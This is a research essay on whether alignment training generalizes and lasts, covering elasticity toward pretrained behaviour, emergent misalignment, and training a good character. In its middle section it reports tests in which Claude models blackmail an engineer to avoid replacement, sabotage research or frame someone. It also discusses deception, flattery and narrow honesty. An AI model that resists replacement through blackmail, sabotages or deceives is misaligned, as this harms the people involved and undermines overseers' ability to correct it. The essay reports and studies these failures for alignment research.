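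Ji and colleagues prove that adding a small third dataset, such as fine-tuning data, worsens compression of both the pretraining data and the alignment data, at rates inversely proportional to their sizes. If there is a thousand times as much pretraining data as alignment data, compression of the alignment data worsens about a thousand times as fast, up to a constant factor. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. They call the tendency to return to pretrained behaviour "elasticity".

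On this account, a disposition lasts if a lot of data supports it, whether or not it has a short description. Honesty could be very simple but still fragile if the model learned it from a small dataset at the end of training. A simple disposition that also helped the model predict much of its pretraining text would be more robust.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. It treats the model as if it had trained on all three datasets together, but developers normally train on them one after another. During fine-tuning, the loss includes only the new data, so it doesn't reward the model for continuing to compress the pretraining text. The theorem also assumes that the responses in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues describe the Pareto assumption as the theorem's main theoretical limitation.

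That limitation matters because pooling the data isn't enough to produce the effect. Suppose each response gets a code based on its share of the combined data, and no response appears in more than one dataset. Adding 1% more data makes every old response's share about 1% smaller, which lengthens every old code by the same 0.014 bits, whether the response came from pretraining or alignment data. The thousandfold difference must therefore come from the theorem's other assumptions.

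Their experiments are more persuasive. They fine-tuned two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, either safe conversation or positive film reviews, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster in the second round of training and ended up lower. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the model approaching its pretrained behaviour. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The pretraining result is consistent with Springer and colleagues' finding that longer pretraining makes models more sensitive to fine-tuning.

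They also saved copies of models during fine-tuning and trained them on each other's answers. Training a later copy on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by a tiny amount, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two losses are for different texts, so the earlier answers may simply have been easier to predict.

If fine-tuning on bad advice partly returns a model to its pretrained state, the misaligned model should behave badly on the same questions as the pretrained one. On 1,414 everyday questions, Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.3 between the two models' harmlessness scores, which accounts for roughly 9% of the variation. So a return to pretrained behaviour may contribute to emergent misalignment, but most of the differences between questions have some other source.

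### Training a good character

Anthropic found a similar problem in some of its Claude models, which behaved well in ordinary conversation but badly when they could take actions. In one fictional test, a model learns that a company is about to replace it and can blackmail an engineer to prevent this. Other tests let the model sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of such cases on average. They think its safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations, hadn't covered situations like these, so it relied on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining.

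Training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI does the right thing helped surprisingly little. Training worked much better when the answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and it worked with far less data when a user faced the dilemma and asked the model for advice.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
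| Similar dilemmas, good actions and reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice worked only when its quality was high. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the model still misbehaved in 19% of cases.

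The last two rows of the table come closest to comparing a narrow good behaviour with a broad one. Both kinds of training nearly eliminated misbehaviour in the tests, but the model trained to give advice did better on a wider automated audit than the models trained on dilemmas resembling the tests. A developer who used only the original tests could have mistaken a narrow improvement for a broad change in the model's dispositions.

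This is almost the reverse of emergent misalignment. A few thousand bad answers about medicine made a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, while about 10,000 examples of good actions in dilemmas barely improved a model's behaviour elsewhere. The model's initial behaviour may explain part of the difference. If a model already does the right thing with probability 0.78, another good example has a loss of only 0.25, so the model learns little from it. A bad answer to which the model gives a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9 and changes the weights much more. Examples of good actions are also ambiguous, since a model could learn to ignore this kind of bait without learning why taking it would be wrong.

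Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories didn't concern blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmlessness, so it hardly tested whether the character would survive training that didn't reinforce it or worked against it. They also found that behaviour on the tests improved faster when the training environments were more varied, even when the variety consisted of extra instructions and tools the model never needed.

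OpenAI had less success with a related method. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about misaligned AI taken from the work behind *Alignment Pretraining*. The model behaved worse in situations similar to the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. Whether the documents showed aligned or misaligned AI made little difference in realistic conversations and agent tasks. OpenAI calls these results early, it tested only one model, and its documents differed from Anthropic's. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a disposition will last because a model learned it early and from general descriptions.

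The documents a model was trained on earlier can also change how it generalizes from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing different statements of how they should behave, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values. The same examples can therefore lead models to different broad rules, because the easiest rule for a model to learn depends on the concepts it already has, much as the length of a program depends on the language it is written in.

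In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations designed to reveal bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Each agent worked on one problem at a time, so these results are mainly evidence that a fix for one problem, such as deception, can extend to new situations. They don't show that the fix would improve a model's behaviour in other ways.

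Anthropic's assessment has become more cautious since May. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often fails to generalize well and that attempts to shape Claude's character frequently affect its behaviour only in a limited range of contexts. Research into how models generalize is now one of the team's priorities. Kutasov and colleagues showed that well-chosen data can produce broad improvements, but Lindsey's assessment suggests that these are still hard to achieve reliably.

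### Whether honesty would have the same advantage

The argument about conditions applies equally to good and bad behaviour. A model that learns to be honest only about medicine needs a gate that detects the topic, unlike a model that learns to be honest about everything. If both fit the training data, and the model can use a concept of honesty as readily as one of misbehaviour, the broad solution should again need smaller weights and tolerate more noise.

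Rao and colleagues' experiment offers some support, since training a misaligned model on safe financial advice also improved its answers to general questions. But that model had behaved well before the researchers trained it on risky advice. The safe examples may have mostly undone the recent change to the adapter, which is easier than teaching a good disposition from scratch.

The simplicity of a rule without exceptions can also work against honesty. Turner, Soligo and colleagues started with a chat model that already had a broad tendency to behave well, and trained it on bad medical advice. The model could have kept that tendency and learned an exception for medicine, but that would have required a condition, and it instead behaved worse on many subjects. If rules without exceptions have an advantage, it favors whichever one fits the current training data. An honest model fine-tuned on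 dishonest answers about one subject might therefore lose more of its honesty than a model that had learned to be honest about each subject separately.

A trained good character may also contain a condition that nobody intended. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a fictional test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Other models trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. If good behaviour depends partly on the model identifying with Claude, it has an "if Claude" condition, which could fail like the "if medical" one.

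Researchers could test whether a good disposition is more robust when it is broad by training two copies of a broadly misaligned model. One copy would be trained to be honest in general, and the other to be honest only about medicine, with a penalty on changes to its behavior on other subjects. They could then add equal amounts of noise to all the weights of both copies, or fine-tune both on unrelated tasks, and compare how much of each copy's honesty remained. Scoring the answers themselves, on medicine and on other subjects, would avoid the main weakness of the experiments on bad advice.
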